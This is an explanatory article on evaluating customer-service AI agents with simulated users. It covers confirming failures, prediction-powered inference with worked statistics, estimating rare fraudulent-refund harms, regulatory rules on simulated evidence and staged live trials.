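Failures need confirming because simulated users and answer keys cause many of them, and chance causes others. At the rates found in CRM-Agent-Bench, 25 to 48 of the shop's 500 verdicts would change even if the update had no effect, about half of them from pass to fail. The shop can run each newly failed task ten more times with each version. If the new version fails eight times and the old one once, the update is probably responsible. A staff member can then play the customer in their own words to see whether the fault depends on the simulator's wording.

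Testing both versions with the same simulator also helps the comparison. If the simulated customers are too polite, both versions get the same treatment, and a fault in one can still show up as a difference in results. This advantage disappears if the developer trained the new version on that simulator.

### Choosing between two agents

When the shop compares two agents, it can choose the worse one if the simulator's error differs between them. Suppose one agent succeeds with 78% of simulated customers and the other with 74%. If the simulator overstates the first agent's success rate by 13 percentage points and the second's by 5, the real rates are 65% and 69%, so the second agent is better despite its lower simulated score.

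Favouritism can cause this kind of error. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues included it among the defects they deliberately introduced, partly because earlier studies had found that language models acting as judges prefer their own output. A shop can reduce the risk by using several simulators, preferably built on different models from the agents it is comparing. If the simulators agree, the ranking is less likely to come from one model's quirks, though they may all share a bias.

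Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who ran the 451-person study, therefore recommend that researchers compare agents broadly with simulated users and then have people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. The smaller set should cover every domain. It should also include both easy and hard tasks, because a simulator's error may vary with difficulty, as Seshadri and colleagues concluded. Researchers should then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

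A small human sample can also reverse a correct ranking by chance. Suppose agent A would succeed with people on 70% of tasks and agent B on 60%, and that on 30% of tasks only one of them would succeed. If people repeat 50 randomly chosen tasks with both agents, B will tie with or beat A about one time in eight. The shop should therefore look at the size of the difference and its margin of error as well as the ranking. If it chose equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it should also weight the results by how common each kind is among its real requests.

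### Certifying a success rate

A supplier might promise that its agent will handle at least 70% of requests correctly. To check this, the shop needs the actual rate, so it can't ignore an error that affects all agents equally.

Suppose the shop draws 2,100 tasks at random from a large collection that represents its requests. It runs all of them with simulated customers and has people repeat a random 100. On those 100 paired tasks, the results are:

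| | Passes with a person | Fails with a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the simulated customer** | 56 | 21 |
| **Fails with the simulated customer** | 8 | 15 |

The agent passes 64% of these tasks with people and 77% with simulated customers. On the other 2,000 tasks, it passes 78% with simulated customers. The standard error of the 78% figure (the typical size of its chance error) is only 0.9 points, so a shop that relied on simulation alone would feel confident that the agent had performed as the supplier promised.

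Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct a large set of predictions with a small set of real observations. For the shop, the corrected estimate is

simulated rate on the 2,000 tasks + (human rate − simulated rate) on the 100 tasks = 78 + (64 − 77) = 65%

The paired tasks show how much the simulator overstates success, and the shop subtracts that amount. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator predicts poorly, though better predictions narrow the margin of error.

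Poor predictions can, however, make it less precise. The difference between the human and simulated results is −1 on 21 of the paired tasks, +1 on 8 and 0 on 71. Its average is −0.13 and its variance is 0.29 − 0.13², or about 0.273. The simulated results on the other tasks have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore

√(0.273/100 + 0.172/2,000) ≈ 5.3 points

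The 100 human results alone have a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/100), or 4.8 points, and adding the 2,100 simulated conversations made the estimate worse.

The correction works well when the simulated results predict which tasks the agent will pass with people. Subtracting the simulated results then removes much of the variation caused by which 100 tasks happened to be chosen. Here the correlation between the two sets of results is only 0.33, so the subtraction adds more variation from the simulator than it removes from the choice of tasks.

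### Giving simulation the right weight

The remedy is to apply only part of the correction. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate on the 2,000 tasks − simulated rate on the 100 tasks)

With λ = 1, this is the full correction above. With λ = 0, the shop ignores the simulator. The most precise estimate of a success rate comes from

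λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

where Y is 1 if the agent passes a task with a person and 0 otherwise, f is the same for the simulated customer, n is the number of paired tasks and N is the number of further simulated ones. The covariance is 0.56 − 0.64 × 0.77, or about 0.067, and the variance of all 2,100 simulated results is about 0.172. This gives

λ = 0.067 / (1.05 × 0.172) ≈ 0.37

The estimate becomes 64 + 0.37 × (78 − 77), or 64.4%, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 73%, so the shop can neither confirm nor rule out the promised 70%.

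About 112 conversations with people would have given the same precision without any simulation. The 2,100 simulated conversations have therefore saved 12 human ones. More simulation would hardly help, because the correlation limits the gain. With the best weight and unlimited simulated runs, n human conversations are worth n / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation:

| Correlation between human and simulated results | Value of 100 human conversations |
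|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.33 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

This also suggests a practical measure of a simulator's quality, the number of human conversations it saves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same statistical method to automatic evaluation metrics.

### A trial with robots

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on a physical task in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A robot arm picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them down in a target place. The researchers recreated each scene in a physics simulator and ran further simulations with objects from a digital library.

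For one robot control program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the average width of the confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulation saved over 25% of the real trials that would otherwise have been needed for that precision. For a second program, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. When the researchers limited the second program to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit. The robot did well with most objects from those positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. The same problem may arise as customer-service agents improve, because rare failures are often harder to predict than common ones.

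They compared each real trial with the average of 20 simulated trials that had slightly different starting positions. A shop could easily do something similar by running every task several times and using the average, which removes some of the chance variation in the simulator's results.

The method's conditions are also easy to break. The paired tasks and the additional simulation-only tasks must come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues took most of their simulated objects from a different collection from the real ones, so their statistical guarantee depends on how well the two collections match. The shop must not have tuned its simulator on the 100 human conversations it uses for the correction. If the people in those conversations were role-playing, the corrected figure estimates success with role-players, who may differ from customers. The corrected figure also includes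 any errors made by the state check, which judged both sets of runs.

### Informal checks and statistical correction

Social scientists who use language models in place of survey respondents also have to choose between trusting a simulation and correcting it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls trusting it the heuristic approach. A researcher using this approach shows that simulated and human answers agree in one study, then uses only simulated answers in a related one. A shop does the same if it finds that its simulator resembles people on some tasks and trusts it on the rest.

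Such agreement can be misleading. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Checking only the effects that were significant in people would have missed this. Similarly, a shop that checks whether its simulator can tell a good agent from a bad one should also check that it finds no difference between two agents that people rate as equal.

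Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for using simulated answers without correction. The first is that the model's training data must not include the situations the researcher wants to study. Otherwise, the model may do well on situations it has seen and worse on new ones. τ-bench's tasks are public, so a model that imitates people well on τ-bench may do worse on a shop's private tasks.

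The second condition is that replacing people with the model must not change the averages the conclusion depends on. A low error rate doesn't ensure this if the errors are more common in one of the groups being compared. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Even a simulator that is usually right could lead the shop to choose the wrong supplier if most of its errors favour the same agent. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be sure of meeting this condition would no longer need the simulation.

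Statistical correction avoids the problem by measuring the error, but its gains so far have been modest. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions alone. In two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. The shop's 12% is therefore fairly typical.

Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on the cost. At SimulatorArena's prices for mathematics conversations ($5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a simulated user), the shop would spend $189 on 2,100 simulated conversations to save about $64 on human ones. A shop that only wanted to know the success rate would do better to pay for more human conversations. But if it had already run the simulations to look for faults, the extra precision would cost almost nothing.

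### Ruling out rare serious harm

Suppose the shop's worst fear is that the agent will pay a refund to a stranger. If this never happens in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 conversations without an incident, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 200 such refunds a year in a shop with 200,000 conversations a year.

Simulation makes a much larger sample practical. After 300,000 runs without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate falls to 1 in 100,000, but only for simulated customers. If real fraudsters use a trick that the simulator never tries, more runs won't reveal it. Prediction-powered inference can't correct for this either, because 100 conversations with people will probably contain no incident from which to estimate the simulator's error.

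A more informative approach divides the rate into two parts:

rate of harm = how often a dangerous situation arises × how often the agent fails in it

The shop's fraud records might show that 1 in 1,000 contacts is an attempt to claim someone else's refund. The shop can then simulate only these attempts, instead of waiting for them to turn up among ordinary requests. If the agent pays in 2% of them, the estimated rate is 1 in 50,000 contacts, or four incidents a year. Badithela and colleagues mention related work that used importance sampling to estimate the safety of self-driving cars from simulations. They caution that the result can be biased because it is hard to model how often situations occur in reality.

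People who find a message that gets a fraudulent refund will use it again, so the 2% failure rate could rise quickly after release even if the simulation had measured it correctly. The shop would do better to make the refund tool block payment until the customer has passed an identity check. Preventing the harm would then depend mainly on a small piece of ordinary code, which is much easier to test than every possible conversation.

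### Rules for simulated evidence in other fields

Regulators in some fields already accept simulated evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) advises manufacturers on how to show the agency that a simulation is reliable enough for its purpose. A manufacturer might, for example, simulate the stresses in a metal implant to find out whether it could break.

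In the FDA's webinar of the same title (2024), agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the procedure. The manufacturer begins with a specific question about the real world, such as whether an implant resists fracture under the worst likely load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then states the context of use, which covers what it will simulate and what other evidence it will use to answer the question.

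Next, it assesses the model risk, the possibility that the simulation will lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. This risk depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation compared with other evidence (*model influence*) and how serious a wrong decision would be (*decision consequence*). A riskier use calls for stronger evidence. For instance, a manufacturer comparing a simulation with laboratory tests might test a single sample for a low-risk use and a statistically adequate number for a high-risk one. The FDA recommends that manufacturers justify their plan before they collect the evidence and judge afterward whether the results are good enough.

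The guidance covers simulations based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes pure machine-learning models. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on drugs, carries the main concepts over to AI. It gives two invented examples:

| Use of AI | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It checks how full every vial of a drug is, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
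| It alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |

The shop can use the same reasoning. Having staff check a sample of each day's refunds makes the release decision less dependent on simulated customers, though a wrong refund is just as serious. Stating the question first would also prevent some common mistakes, such as asking whether the agent passes 80% of the tests instead of whether it refunds the right item to the right customer.

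The technical reasons for trusting engineering simulations apply less well to simulated users. Engineers have good reason to expect the equations for a metal implant to hold under loads they haven't tested. No comparable equations describe a customer, so a simulator that imitates people well when they ask for refunds may imitate them poorly when they complain about a late delivery.

Virtual tests of automated vehicles fall between these two cases. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems allow manufacturers to use virtual tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing the results with those of physical tests. A car's braking can be modeled from physics, but simulating a pedestrian or driver raises much the same problem as simulating a customer. The requirement to repeat some virtual tests as physical ones is similar to the advice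 to repeat some simulated conversations with real people.

### From simulation to live customers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also treats field testing as a separate source of evidence. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) combines model testing to check a system's claimed abilities, red-teaming to provoke failures, and field testing to examine how people interact with the system in regular use. Simulated users can help with model testing and red-teaming, but field testing requires people.

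Nubank screened agents in simulation before testing them live, an approach that Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". Simulation narrows the choice, but the decision rests on real behaviour. This works best when the candidates differ clearly. In four experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were smaller. A shop should therefore test several agents live when they are closely matched, instead of only the top scorer. It could also occasionally give a rejected agent a small live trial to check the screening.

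The shop can limit the risk of a live trial by running it in stages. First, the agent could draft replies that staff check and send, so that no refund goes out without approval. It could then handle refunds under £20 for 1% of customers, with a rule that any payment to the wrong person stops the trial. These limits also restrict what the shop learns, because a trial with small refunds would reveal little about how the agent handles customers who are owed £500 and may argue for longer.

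A useful trial doesn't have to be very large. If the true success rate is about 65%, roughly 970 conversations are enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 70%, the shop would need about 1,370 conversations with each agent. Deciding which conversations succeeded is harder, because a live request has no goal state to compare the result with. Staff would have to check a random sample against the policy and the records, and wait long enough to see whether customers come back with the same problem.

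Live conversations can also improve the simulation. The shop could write a script from each real request, run it with a simulated customer and compare the results, much as Badithela and colleagues recreated each real scene in their simulator. The script should include only what the customer wanted and knew at the start. If it also includes details that emerged from the agent's questions, the simulated customer has an advantage the real one lacked. For the correction to be valid, the shop would need to write its other scripts the same way, from a random sample of the same requests.

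The shop would also need to update the correction regularly. The FDA's draft warns that an AI model may perform differently when its inputs change over time. A new returns policy, a new agent or a new model behind the simulated customers could each change the 13-point gap between simulated and human results. After any such change, the shop would need a new sample of people before relying on the corrected rate again.
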